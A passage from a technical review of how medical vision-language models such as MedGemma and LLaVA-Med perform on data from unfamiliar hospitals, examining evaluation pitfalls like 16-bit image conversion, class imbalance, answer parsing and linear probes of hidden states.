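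They measure relative robustness, which is the score on the shifted data divided by the score on familiar data. Their baselines include a model fine-tuned in the same way but without images. The table gives their results for LLaVA-Med with (IA)³. The two middle columns show closed-ended accuracy, first on familiar data and then on shifted data.

| Dataset and shift | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Relative robustness, open-ended |
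|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE: CT and MRI to X-ray | 0.85 → 0.64 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.79 |
| SLAKE: other questions to organ size | 0.87 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.97 |
| OVQA: hand, chest and head to leg | 0.84 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.76 |
| OVQA: other questions to organ system | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.39 | 0.59 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: men to women | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.55 → 0.52 | 1.01 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: white to other patients | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.42 | 1.08 |
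| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: over 60 to under 40 | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.34 | 1.06 |

New types of question reduced performance the most. Averaged over the three lighter fine-tuning methods, LLaVA-Med kept 54% of its closed-ended accuracy on SLAKE's size questions but 98% of its open-ended score. On OVQA's organ-system questions, it kept 63% of its open-ended score but 94% of its closed-ended accuracy. Kahl and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, where some questions closely resemble the "new" ones, so the model has in effect practised the answer. The largest single fall came when all the weights were trained on OVQA, and accuracy on organ-system questions dropped from 0.76 to 0.08. These questions have two options, so guessing would score about 0.5. The model was therefore either systematically wrong or not choosing between the options.

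The SLAKE result is uncertain because it rests on few questions. The test set has only 56 size questions, and probably only 17 of them are closed-ended, since the single-run accuracies (0.35, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.71) are all multiples of 1/17 to two decimals. With 17 questions, one answer changes the accuracy by about six percentage points.

Relative robustness can also make a collapse look mild. A fall in accuracy from 0.88 to 0.50 on two-option questions gives a relative robustness of 0.57, even though 0.50 is no better than guessing. Star ratings start at one, so a drop from 3.0 to 1.77 stars gives a relative robustness of 0.59 even though the score above the minimum has fallen by more than 60%.

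Comparing a model with a version that never saw an image shows how much the images help. On familiar CT and MRI questions, LLaVA-Med with LoRA scored 0.88 and its image-free version scored 0.64. On X-rays, the model scored 0.45 and the image-free version 0.47, so the 24-point benefit from the images disappeared. The shift to X-rays does not by itself explain this failure, because LLaVA-Med with (IA)³ still gained 17 points from the images, and LLaVA 1.6 with LoRA also kept its benefit.

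On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, LLaVA-Med's performance mostly rose when it was tested on patients unlike those in its training data. Kahl and colleagues doubt that this shows robustness, because accuracy was low to start with. A model can also score higher on a new group just because the questions about that group are easier, which may have happened here. In the baseline without images, accuracy fell from 0.60 on patients over 60 to 0.34 on patients under 40, so the answers that usually fit the older patients no longer did. With images, accuracy rose, perhaps because more of the younger patients have clear X-rays, which are easy to answer questions about.

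No fine-tuning method was consistently the most robust. Relative robustness varied more between shifts than between methods, except on OVQA, where it varied more between methods because full fine-tuning failed. Medical pre-training also made little difference, with LLaVA-Med and LLaVA 1.6 tying on 64% to 90% of the questions.

### Corrupted images in place of a new hospital

An easier test is to corrupt images from a familiar dataset. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) built the MediMeta-C benchmark this way in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They applied seven types of distortion, at five levels of severity, to five datasets, which makes 175 corrupted test sets. The distortions cover noise, blur, changes of brightness or contrast, and compression errors, and the datasets consist of blood cell images, mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and retinal scans.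 The contrastive medical models they tested degraded severely.

Imam and colleagues also propose a remedy, RobustMedCLIP, which adds LoRA adapters to the image encoder of BioMedCLIP, a model trained on figures from journal articles. They train the adapters on 1% to 10% of the clean images from each dataset, without any corrupted images, and report that RobustMedCLIP resists corruption better than BioMedCLIP.

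Their main score for a corruption c sums a model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose model:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_CLIP(s, c).

A low score means few errors on corrupted images, but the model may still be much less accurate on them than on clean images. Suppose CLIP's average error on corrupted images is 50%. A model whose error rises from 10% on clean images to 20% on corrupted ones scores 0.4, and one whose error rises from 40% to 45% scores 0.9. The first model has the better score but lost twice as many points of accuracy. RobustMedCLIP was trained on labelled examples from each dataset, unlike the models used as released, so part of its advantage may come from being better at the task itself. Imam and colleagues also publish the error on clean images, and readers need both figures to judge how much accuracy was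 lost.

Corrupting images leaves most of the differences between hospitals untested. A blurred X-ray still shows the same patient, with the same label from the same labeller, and the prevalence of disease in the dataset is unchanged. Kahl and colleagues compared corruption with a change of modality, using LLaVA-Med with (IA)³ on SLAKE. The model kept 98%, 94% and 87% of its closed-ended accuracy under weak, medium and strong mixtures of blur, noise and brightness changes, but only 75% when moved from CT and MRI to X-rays. A hospital that tested only with these corruptions would have underestimated the loss. Corruption is still useful for measuring the effect of image damage, because the patient and label stay fixed and any drop in accuracy must come from the damage.

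### Harder tasks and other kinds of image

*SURE-VQA* changes one attribute at a time, but some comparisons change nearly everything at once. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA, LLaVA-Med, Gemma and MedGemma on four tasks that they ordered by difficulty: brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on CheXpert X-rays, melanoma on skin photographs, and invasive breast cancer on microscope slides. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative images, with six forms of question per image.

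Performance fell as the tasks became harder. When prompted to answer in one word, MedGemma averaged an F1 of 83 on brain tumours, 59 on pneumonia and 38 on breast cancer slides. Medical fine-tuning gave no consistent advantage. On brain tumours, MedGemma beat Gemma, but LLaVA-Med scored 25 against LLaVA's 66. McLaughlin and colleagues describe most results on pneumonia and breast cancer as near random.

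The F1 score expected from guessing depends on how a model guesses. On a balanced test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 67, one that always answers "no" scores 0, and one that guesses evenly scores about 50. Accuracy is easier to interpret because it is about 50% in all three cases. LLaVA-Med was right on exactly 50% of the pneumonia images with every form of question. Its F1 was 0 when the question offered options A and B and 67 otherwise, as it would be if the model always chose "no pneumonia" in the first case and always reported disease in the second. MedGemma was right on 56% to 76% of the same images, depending on the wording, so it had not collapsed. With 100 images, the margin of error near 50% is about ten points either way, so an accuracy of 55% cannot be distinguished from guessing.

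The tasks differ in organ, image type, dataset and difficulty, and probably in how much similar material was in the models' training data. The pneumonia task requires telling patients with pneumonia from patients with no finding, which is easier than telling pneumonia from other lung disease. McLaughlin and colleagues checked whether the question format understated the models' ability. They had each model describe the image freely and gave the description to GPT-5.1, which diagnosed from the text alone. MedGemma's F1 on pneumonia rose only to 64, and every model stayed near chance on the breast cancer slides.

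Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on unfamiliar images than it was before. Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, studied this in MedSAM, a segmentation model that outlines a structure in an image when given a box around it. They measured Dice, which is twice the area shared by the drawn and true outlines, divided by the sum of the two areas. A Dice of 1 is a perfect match. They fine-tuned MedSAM on skin photographs, then tested it on skin photographs from another source and on breast ultrasound and mammograms.

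Standard LoRA raised Dice by 0.021 on the familiar skin photographs and by 0.026 on those from the other source, but lowered it by 0.176 on the breast images. With adapters only in the image encoder, Dice on the breast images fell by 0.043. To look for the reason, Haralovic and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two networks' activations are on the same images. Dice on the breast images fell less when the activations of the decoder, which draws the outline, stayed closer to the original, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.76. For the image encoder, the correlation was only 0.09. On the skin photographs from the other source, most decoder measures showed no relation to performance.

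These correlations pool results that share images and starting weights, so Haralovic and colleagues treat their p-values as descriptive. Keeping the adapters out of the decoder was a more direct test, and it supports their account. But full fine-tuning also changed the decoder and lost only 0.018, the least of all. It used a tenth of the learning rate, so the size of the changes may matter more than their location. LoRA helped on photographs from another source, which are the closer comparison for an unseen hospital because the type of image stays the same. However, that test was on outlining skin lesions, and it doesn't show whether LoRA would help with yes/no answers on chest X-rays, where Sadanandan and Behzadan's adapters trained on Boston data fail on PadChest.

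### Separating the causes of a drop

If a cross-dataset test shows that a model performs worse on a second hospital's data than on the first's, the second hospital has enough reason to be careful. To attribute the drop to the scanner, the patients or the labels, a researcher has to hold the other factors fixed or measure their effect.

Prevalence is the simplest to remove, because its effect follows from arithmetic. Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity, with subscript 1 for the home hospital and 2 for the new one. The change in accuracy is then

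(π₂ − π₁)(r₁ − s₁) + π₂(r₂ − r₁) + (1 − π₂)(s₂ − s₁).

The first term is the change in accuracy that would occur if recall and specificity stayed the same. Suppose prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, recall falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and specificity stays at 0.7. Accuracy drops from 80% to 71%. Eight of the nine points come from prevalence and one from lower recall. Recall and specificity may change because the new patients have milder or different disease, so the other two terms still mix several causes.

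A researcher can train a second model at the new hospital to learn whether its patients are harder to diagnose. Suppose a model from hospital A has an AUROC of 0.90 on A's patients and 0.80 on B's, and a model of the same design trained on the same number of images from B reaches 0.82 on B's patients. Then only two of the ten points lost at B come from having trained elsewhere, and the other eight come from harder cases or noisier labels at B. The same radiologists could relabel a sample from both hospitals to separate those two explanations.

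When training a second model is impractical, the untuned model gives a rougher version of this check. Kahl and colleagues report that LLaVA-Med before any fine-tuning scored 0.60 on the closed-ended CT and MRI questions and 0.31 on the X-ray questions. The LoRA version lost the same proportion of its accuracy. LLaVA 1.6 before fine-tuning scored 0.56 on the CT and MRI questions and 0.75 on the X-ray questions, so the difficulty of the X-ray questions depends on the model.

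Reversing or combining shifts can test an explanation further. Kahl and colleagues repeated the SLAKE experiment, holding out MRI instead of X-rays and questions about position instead of questions about size. Performance fell more on open-ended questions than on closed-ended ones, the opposite of the original result. The first experiment alone might have suggested that closed-ended questions are generally more fragile. On OVQA, they changed the body part and the question type together, and the model kept a smaller share of its performance than under either change alone.

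Other experiments examine where in the model errors arise. *Beyond Accuracy: Robustness Analysis of Encoders and Fusion in Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes among errors that begin in an encoder, errors that spread between image and text, and errors that grow where the model combines the two. Across three question sets, the choice of encoder alone changed the loss of accuracy by up to 25%, and disturbances that affected both image and text did the most harm. The shifts were artificial, so the results do not yet show which part of a model fails when the images come from a different hospital.

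## When the collapse comes from the evaluation: image files, class balance and answer parsing

In March 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan reported in *Consistent but Dangerous* that MedGemma 4B, as released, correctly answered 42.3% of 861 yes/no questions about PadChest X-rays. At least one rewording changed its answer on 81.7% of the questions (the any-flip rate). In the August 2026 version of *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen*, they tested the same unmodified model on 861 PadChest questions and reported 78.7% accuracy and an any-flip rate of 74%. Because the model had not changed, the 36-point gain in accuracy must come from how they tested it. Their fine-tuned versions improved too, but they may have trained those differently, so the unmodified model is the cleaner comparison.

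### What conversion does to a 16-bit X-ray

In the August version, Sadanandan and Behzadan mention that the PadChest files are 16-bit, meaning each pixel holds a value from 0 to 65,535. MedGemma's image encoder expects 8-bit pixels, from 0 to 255. Before converting an image, they find the values at its 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, lo and hi, and stretch the range between them:

new value = 255 × (v − lo) / (hi − lo), with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 255 set to 255.

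To see what can happen without this step, suppose an X-ray scanner records values up to 4,095, as a 12-bit detector does, and saves them in a 16-bit file. The last column uses lo = 100 and hi = 2,600.

| Part of the image | Value in the file | Cut off at 255 | Remainder after division by 256 | Divided by 256 | Percentile window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air beside the body | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
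| Lung | 800 | 255 | 32 | 3 | 71 |
| Rib | 1,500 | 255 | 220 | 5 | 143 |
| Heart | 2,400 | 255 | 96 | 9 | 235 |
| Metal marker | 4,000 | 255 | 160 | 15 | 255 |

Cutting values off at 255 turns the whole chest white. Keeping only the remainder after dividing by 256, as an 8-bit cast does in NumPy, scrambles the picture, so neighbouring lung pixels of 767 and 768 become 255 and 0. Dividing by 256 keeps the order of the greys but leaves only 16 of them, all close to black. *Pneumonia Diagnosis through pixels* (2024) describes this effect in 16-bit lung CT files, which looked pitch black on ordinary monitors before rescaling.

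Converting an image can erase the finding even if the result looks normal. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) covers X-rays of metal welds, where the weld spans more than 6,000 grey levels and inspectors need to see differences of about 70. Dividing pixel values by 256 would leave about 23 grey levels for the weld, and a difference of 70 original levels would usually disappear. The study therefore requires the inspection protocol to specify the conversion.

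Percentile windows also have a weakness, because the content of each image sets the range. If metal covered more than 0.5% of the made-up X-ray, hi would rise to 4,000 and the heart would darken from 235 to 150. Windowing also doesn't correct inverted images. Bustos and colleagues describe a metadata code in PadChest, MONOCHROME1, which means the lowest value should appear white. Software that ignores the code gives the model a negative, with white lungs and dark bones.

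### Whether the conversion explains the difference

The first version of the August paper, from April 2026, contains the March results: an accuracy of 42.3% (42.4% in some tables) and 703 flips in 861 questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not mention 16-bit files in that version. They added artificial distortions to images that were already 8-bit and did not describe the conversion. The percentile window and the higher score therefore appeared together, but the main text of the August version does not discuss the earlier figures or compare the model's answers with and without the window.

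Corrected labels could raise accuracy, but they can't change a model's answers, and the answers changed between the two versions. MedGemma's flip rate fell, and LLaVA-Rad's share of "yes" answers dropped from 99.3% to 89.6%. A new prompt, or a new way of reading "yes" and "no" from the model, could change the answers but would probably have affected the Boston results too, and those barely changed for the adapted MedGemma. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability of "yes" and the truth (1 or 0), went from 0.132 to 0.127 on the Boston questions and from 0.175 to 0.075 on PadChest. The comparison is loose, because the Boston test grew from 98 to 196 questions and the adapter may have changed. Still, it suggests a cause specific to PadChest, and the image files are the obvious candidate.

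The distortion test in the April version fits this explanation. Noise, blur and similar damage lowered the unmodified model's accuracy only from 42.4% to between 37% and 39%. A small drop is what we would expect if the conversion had already ruined the images, but also if the model answered mostly from the wording of the question.

Faulty conversion is therefore the most likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. Sadanandan and Behzadan released code with the August version. Running the unmodified model with and without the window, with everything else fixed, would show whether this explanation is correct.

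The flip rate fell by much less than the accuracy rose, and part of the remaining 74% flip rate may also come from the test. Of the 4,251 rewordings in the August test, 750 change the clinical operation, for example to "Can you rule out X?", so a flip on them may be correct. That averages almost one per question, enough in principle to produce most of the flips. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan removed them and 107 others that reverse the question, the adapted MedGemma still flipped on 104 of the 114 questions it had flipped on before. The main text doesn't report this for the unmodified model.

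### Comparing accuracy with the majority answer

According to Sadanandan and Behzadan's March paper, the right answer is "yes" for 81% of the 861 questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 81%. Unmodified MedGemma scores below that in both papers. With 861 questions, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so even the August result of 78.7% cannot be distinguished from a constant "yes" on accuracy alone. LLaVA-Rad had the best PadChest accuracy in the March paper, 82.6%, and it answered "yes" almost every time.

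Accuracy alone can't show whether MedGemma had any diagnostic skill. With 81% "yes" labels, an accuracy of 42.3% is compatible with anything from 29% recall and 100% specificity (a balanced accuracy of 0.64) to 52% recall and 0% specificity (0.26). If the August test kept the same labels, 78.7% is compatible with any balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.87. MedGemma could therefore have had some skill but rarely answered "yes" when its accuracy appeared to collapse in the first paper, and it could have had no skill when its accuracy recovered in the second.

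Always giving the majority answer is also too low a baseline for this set. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran each model again without the image and sorted the questions by whether the answer flipped and whether it depended on the image. Changing a yes/no answer makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, so we can calculate each model's accuracy without images from their counts. Unmodified MedGemma answered 844 of the 861 questions (98%) correctly without images.

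Because 81% of the labels are "yes", a model can reach 98% without images only if the wording of the questions also gives away most of the "no" answers. One of the "no" questions asks about "any acute abnormality" instead of naming a finding. If many others do the same, a model could tell "yes" questions from "no" questions by their wording. In that case, the adapted MedGemma's 91.4% in August, ten points above the score for always answering "yes", is weaker evidence of diagnostic skill than it appears.

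By the same arithmetic, adding the X-ray lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 98% to 42%. A model that is bad at detecting disease might lose some accuracy when given the image. Nearly black or white images could lower it more, because a model that detects no finding in them may answer "no" to most questions, and most of the correct answers are "yes".

### Scores far below chance

In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan report that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5-mini scored 5.6% on PadChest, 9.2% on VinDr-CXR and 52.0% on the Boston images. They tested it only on the 500 hardest questions, which they chose by counting how many models flipped on each. If there were 500 from each dataset, the model got 28 of the PadChest questions right, while tossing a coin would get about 250 right.

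A model that ignores the image can do worse than a coin toss, but only up to a point. If a share π of the right answers is "yes" and the model answers "yes" with probability a regardless of the label, then

accuracy = πa + (1 − π)(1 − a),

which always lies between π and 1 − π. Such a model can't score below the share of the rarer label, apart from sampling error. A score of 5.6% therefore needs a test set in which one label is very rare, or answers that run against the labels, or a fault in the scoring.

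The simplest combination is a model that almost always answers "no" on questions whose right answer is almost always "yes". If 94.4% of the labels were "yes", a constant "no" would score 5.6%. In the 861-question set, where 81% of the labels are "yes", it would score 19%, so this explanation requires that selecting hard questions raised the share of "yes" labels. That could happen if models' answers flip mostly on questions about faint findings that are present. Most of the selected questions would then have "yes" as the right answer, and a model that tends to answer "no" would get them wrong. Selecting questions by flips does not by itself push accuracy towards zero, because each flipped pair contains one right answer.

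GPT-5-mini's flip rates of 8.7% on PadChest and 11.8% on VinDr-CXR fit this account, since a model that seldom varies its answer should have low flip rates. Its 52.0% accuracy in Boston also fits if "yes" is the right answer to about half of the hard questions there. But its Boston flip rate was 19.3%, so it cannot have answered "no" to everything.

Selecting questions by a model's own behaviour can produce even lower scores. In the March test, removing the image changed unmodified MedGemma's answer on 492 PadChest questions. By the counts in Sadanandan and Behzadan's tables, the answer with the image was right on six of them, or 1.2%. Because the model was right on 98% of all questions without the image, selecting the questions where its answer changed mostly selects the errors it made with the image.

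Swapped labels are a less likely cause. If the scoring program had exchanged "yes" and "no", GPT-5-mini's true accuracy would be 94.4% on PadChest and 90.8% on VinDr-CXR. If it had swapped only some labels at random, the true accuracy would have to be at least as high, because the observed score would lie between the true accuracy and one minus it. Such high scores are improbable on hard questions, but they are possible because "hard" here means only that other models flipped. A fault in the shared labels would also have affected the other models, yet the adapted MedGemma scored 82.1% on PadChest in the same study, so the swap would have to be confined to GPT-5-mini's run or to the selected questions.

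Unreadable replies could also produce the score. If 90% of GPT-5-mini's replies contained no clear answer and the program counted them as wrong, 56% accuracy on the rest would give 5.6% overall. Sadanandan and Behzadan say they exclude such replies, but GPT-5-mini is missing from their list of exclusion rates. Comparing the number of "yes", "no" and unreadable replies with the labels of the 500 questions would show which explanation is right.

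### Answers left out of the score

PSF-Med's program looks for words such as "present" or "absent" in the model's reply, and otherwise classifies the first token. It leaves out replies that it cannot classify as "yes" or "no", including "Yes, there is no pneumothorax", which contains both. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded 3.2% of the replies from MedGemma 4B, mostly hedges such as "possibly", and 8.7% of those from RadFM, another radiology model. They also excluded 6.2% of LLaVA-Rad's replies, mostly refusals.

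If the program excludes a share e of the replies and the model is right on a share a of the rest, its accuracy over all questions lies between a(1 − e), if every excluded reply was wrong, and a(1 − e) + e, if every one was right. On VinDr-CXR, MedGemma 4B scored 57.2% and MedGemma 27B scored 57.6%. With exclusion rates of 3.2% and 3.8%, the ranges are 55.4–58.6% and 55.4–59.2%, so either model could be ahead. These exclusion rates are averages for each model and may differ between hospitals.

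Models probably hedge more on difficult images, so excluding hedged answers tends to remove cases that the models would get wrong. It can also lower the flip rate. If a model answers "yes" to one wording of a question and "possibly" to the next, a clinician gets two different replies, but the program does not count a flip.

Reading the scores for "yes" and "no" directly avoids exclusions, as in the tests on the 861 PadChest questions, but it also forces a model that would have written "cannot determine" to choose one. The data can still be incomplete. Sadanandan and Behzadan obtained usable results from LLaVA-Rad on only 78 of 98 Boston questions with this method, which they attribute to "parsing differences".

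Differences like these make published scores hard to combine. MedGemma 4B scored 59.0% on PSF-Med's larger PadChest set. That is between the 42.3% and 78.7% on the smaller set, but the questions and the method of reading answers both differ. The public leaderboard from the same group, SAIL Lab, uses 8,445 PadChest questions and reports pairwise flip rates, which are not comparable with the any-flip rates of 81.7% and 74%.

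### Near-chance AUROCs from contrastive models

In Bouaziz and colleagues' test on CheXpert, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP reached AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.58, far below the expert-level result that Tiu and colleagues published for CheXzero. The way the images, prompts or labels were prepared could explain these low scores, but class balance and parsing cannot.

Bouaziz and colleagues use one pipeline to convert all their images to greyscale, resize them to 224 by 224 pixels and normalise them. A shared pipeline makes models easier to compare, but it can penalise a model trained on images prepared differently. They also note that evaluations of such models can depend strongly on how researchers build the dataset and word the prompts.

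The same average AUROC over five findings can result from different faults. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.9 for every finding. If the researcher swaps the positive and negative prompts for two findings, their AUROCs become 0.1 and the average falls to 0.58. If the researcher instead matches four findings with the wrong columns of labels, and these score about 0.5, the average is also 0.58. A model that transfers badly might score 0.58 on each finding. Separate results for each finding would distinguish these cases, though a mismatched column may score somewhat above 0.5 because diseases often occur together.

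Another result from the same study also suggests a fault. Six of the seven image networks that Bouaziz and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on one finding, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but every network was near 0.5 in the supplementary test on the full set of CheXpert labels described earlier. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record all the settings for every experiment, so it may no longer be possible to find the cause. The best test would be to run CheXzero with its original code and prompts on the CheXpert test images, confirm the published score, and then replace one part at a time with its counterpart from the shared pipeline.

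### Checks to run before blaming the model

The order below puts first the errors that would invalidate every later result.

1. Look at the images as the encoder receives them, after all conversion. Compare the minimum, maximum and number of distinct greys between hospitals, and confirm that lungs are dark and bones are light.
2. Use the same code to reproduce a score that the model's developers have published. If it comes out far too low, the code or its settings are probably at fault.
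3. Count how often each right answer occurs with each model answer. Calculate recall, specificity and balanced accuracy, and compare accuracy with a constant "yes", a constant "no" and the model's own answers without the image.
4. If accuracy is clearly below the share of the rarer label, read a few dozen wrong answers beside the original reports. Look for swapped labels, reversed questions and replies that the program misread.
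5. Count the excluded replies separately for each hospital, and recalculate accuracy with all of them wrong and then with all of them right.
6. Find out how the researchers chose the questions. If they chose them for difficulty or flips, repeat the test on a random sample from the same hospital.
7. If the score still differs from an earlier test of the same model, rerun the earlier test and change one setting at a time, starting with the image conversion.

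## Accuracy at chance with diagnostic information left inside the model

A model may still score at chance at a new hospital after the image files, labels and answer parsing have all passed inspection. It may be unable to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Or it may rank them well but score them all on the same side of the cut-off, in which case the diagnosis can still be recovered from the scores.

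### Scores that move while the cut-off stays

Suppose a model gives every patient with a pneumothorax at its home hospital a logit margin of +1 and every other patient there a margin of −1. Its output is "yes" when the margin is above zero, so it is always right. At a new hospital, every margin is 3 lower, which puts patients with a pneumothorax at −2 and the others at −4. Every output is now "no", and balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.5. The AUROC is still 1, because subtracting 3 from every margin doesn't change how the patients are ranked. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −3 would make every output correct again.

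The flip rate improves at the same time. If rewording a question can move its margin by 1.5 in either direction, it can flip any answer at the home hospital, where every margin is 1 away from zero. At the new hospital, the margin closest to zero is 2 away, so no answer flips.

Lower margins are not always a fault. In a well-calibrated model, the margin is the log odds of disease:

margin = evidence from the image + log(π / (1 − π)),

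where π is the prevalence. Going from a hospital where half the patients have the disease to one where 4.7% do lowers the second term by 3. A patient with a margin of −2 has a 12% chance of disease, so "no" is the likelier answer. Whether it is the better answer depends on costs. A cut-off at zero treats a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm as equally bad, and few hospitals would agree.

In practice, the scores of patients with and without the disease overlap, and a change of hospital can make the model rank patients less accurately as well as shift their scores. A model whose accuracy has collapsed is worth repairing only if it still ranks patients with the disease above those without it often enough.

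### Two models that found no pneumothorax

Kale and Bajwa provide the most detailed chest X-ray evidence on this. They asked five open models 6,048 yes/no questions about ChestX-ray14 images. The questions cover seven findings, with 72 images for each combination of finding, label, sex and age band. Each finding therefore has 432 positive and 432 negative images, and every demographic group has the same mix of findings and labels.

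Across all seven findings, accuracy was 69.8% for MedGemma 4B, 62.0% for Lingshu-7B, 53.4% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, 51.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 50.2% for MedVLM-R1. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the three share an architecture, but their pneumothorax results differed. Lingshu detected 67% of the 432 cases and MedGemma 38%, while HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" for all 432 patients with a pneumothorax and all 432 without one. Their explanations were fluent. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, would describe how a pneumothorax looks on an X-ray and then write that the image showed no such sign.

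Neither model answered "no" to every question. HuatuoGPT-Vision output "yes" for 48% of the patients with atelectasis, but its balanced accuracy there was about 0.5, so it must have output "yes" for about the same share of patients without it. Its answers depended on the finding named in the question and hardly at all on whether the patient had it.

Kale and Bajwa then tried to explain the zeros away.

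- **Prompt.** Qwen2.5-VL's recall stayed at zero with all four prompt formats. With the one-word prompt, HuatuoGPT-Vision said "yes" to 79.2% of patients with a nodule, 69.4% of those with an effusion and 6.2% of those with a pneumothorax.
- **Resolution.** The main test shrank images to 512 by 512 pixels, which might erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Qwen2.5-VL found none of 100 cases at that size and none at the full 1,024 by 1,024. A sample of 100 still leaves room for a true detection rate of up to about 3%.
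- **Other diseases in the image.** Both models also scored zero on the 210 images labelled with pneumothorax alone.
- **Scale.** Qwen2.5-VL-72B, about ten times larger, found 19 of the 432 cases and had a balanced accuracy of 0.516. MedGemma improved more with size, from 38% of cases at 4 billion parameters to 57% at 27 billion.

The 79.2% overstates how much the one-word prompt helped. Kale and Bajwa report that false alarms for nodule and effusion rose by about as much as recall, so balanced accuracy barely changed. The prompt made HuatuoGPT-Vision more likely to answer "yes" about nodules but no better at detecting them. The result does show that the model's bias toward answering "no" is much stronger for pneumothorax than for nodule or effusion.

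Kale and Bajwa describe the 72B model's result as still at chance. The figures imply that the model detected 19 of the 432 cases and raised about 5 false alarms among the 432 healthy patients. That difference is larger than luck would usually produce, but the model missed the other 413 cases, so it is of no use in a clinic.

The study compares different models but does not test any one model on data from both the hospital it was trained on and a new one. Nobody has shown that Qwen2.5-VL or HuatuoGPT-Vision can detect a pneumothorax on any X-rays, so their scores of zero may have nothing to do with unfamiliar data.

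### What a better cut-off could recover

Kale and Bajwa measured how far the models' answers were from "yes" using the logit margin at the first token of the reply. On images with a pneumothorax, the margin averaged −3.91 for Qwen2.5-VL, its lowest for any finding, and −1.10 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Kale and Bajwa conclude that both models firmly reject pneumothorax. However, a low average among sick patients means little without comparing it with the margins of healthy patients. MedGemma averaged −3.19 on the same images but still found 38% of the cases, because its margins vary widely from patient to patient.

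The AUROC compares the scores a model gives to sick and healthy patients. It was 0.586 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.641 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, so both models tended to give sick patients slightly higher scores. Kale and Bajwa infer that the score contains the diagnostic information and that the threshold fails.

That is true only of the little information there is. If a higher margin never means a lower chance of disease, no cut-off can give a balanced accuracy above the AUROC. So the best possible result is 0.586 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.641 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. A typical result would be lower. If the margins of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d widths (standard deviations) apart, then

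AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and best balanced accuracy = Φ(d / 2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. These formulas give 0.56 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.60 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. They also give 0.76 for Lingshu, whose actual figure with the ordinary cut-off is 0.767, so the approximation is a reasonable one.

With a balanced accuracy of 0.56, Qwen2.5-VL might flag 242 of the 432 sick patients and 190 of the 432 healthy ones. In a hospital where 2.6% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, as in the eight-label version of ChestX-ray14, about 3.3% of the patients it flagged would have one, compared with 2.6% of patients chosen at random.

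MedGemma has more to gain from a better cut-off. Its AUROC of 0.795 corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of about 0.72, but it reached 0.663. Of the four models, it comes closest to the made-up example of a useful ranking with a badly placed cut-off.

### Whether the finding is "suppressed at the output"

The model might score poorly because the last step of its computation discards a diagnosis it had already computed. Kale and Bajwa argue that the finding is "represented inside the model but suppressed at the output." Their evidence is a linear probe trained on the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. They tested the probe using five-fold cross-validation, split by patient. In the table of their results, all columns after the first are AUROCs for pneumothorax, and "no drain" leaves out positive images with a visible chest drain.

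| Model | Recall, ChestX-ray14 | Margin, ChestX-ray14 | Probe, ChestX-ray14 | Probe, no drain | Probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 37.7% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67.1% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

The ChestX-ray14 results don't support the suppression claim, which requires the hidden state to separate patients much better than the output does. The probes of both failing models did slightly worse than the models' own margins. This can happen because the margin is already close to a linear probe. A model computes its "yes" and "no" scores by rescaling the last hidden state and multiplying it by two fixed lists of weights, which were set during training. A new probe can find better weights, but it had fewer than 900 images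 to learn them from.

An earlier layer could hold more diagnostic information. Kale and Bajwa found that pneumothorax was easiest to read at layer 1 in Qwen2.5-VL, with a peak of 0.634, and became harder to read towards the output. But picking the best of many layers after seeing the results favours layers that scored well by chance. When they chose the layer using only the training patients, the figure fell to 0.578, no higher than the margin's 0.586.

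Even these weak signals may come from something other than the disease. Some pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14 show patients after treatment, with the air drained and the drainage tube still in the chest. In a sample of 150 positives, MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL each labeled slightly more than half as having a tube. A probe that detected only the tube would score above chance. When the positives were limited to 92 with no visible tube, the scores of the two failing models' probes dropped below 0.5, and those of the working models' probes each dropped by about 0.19.

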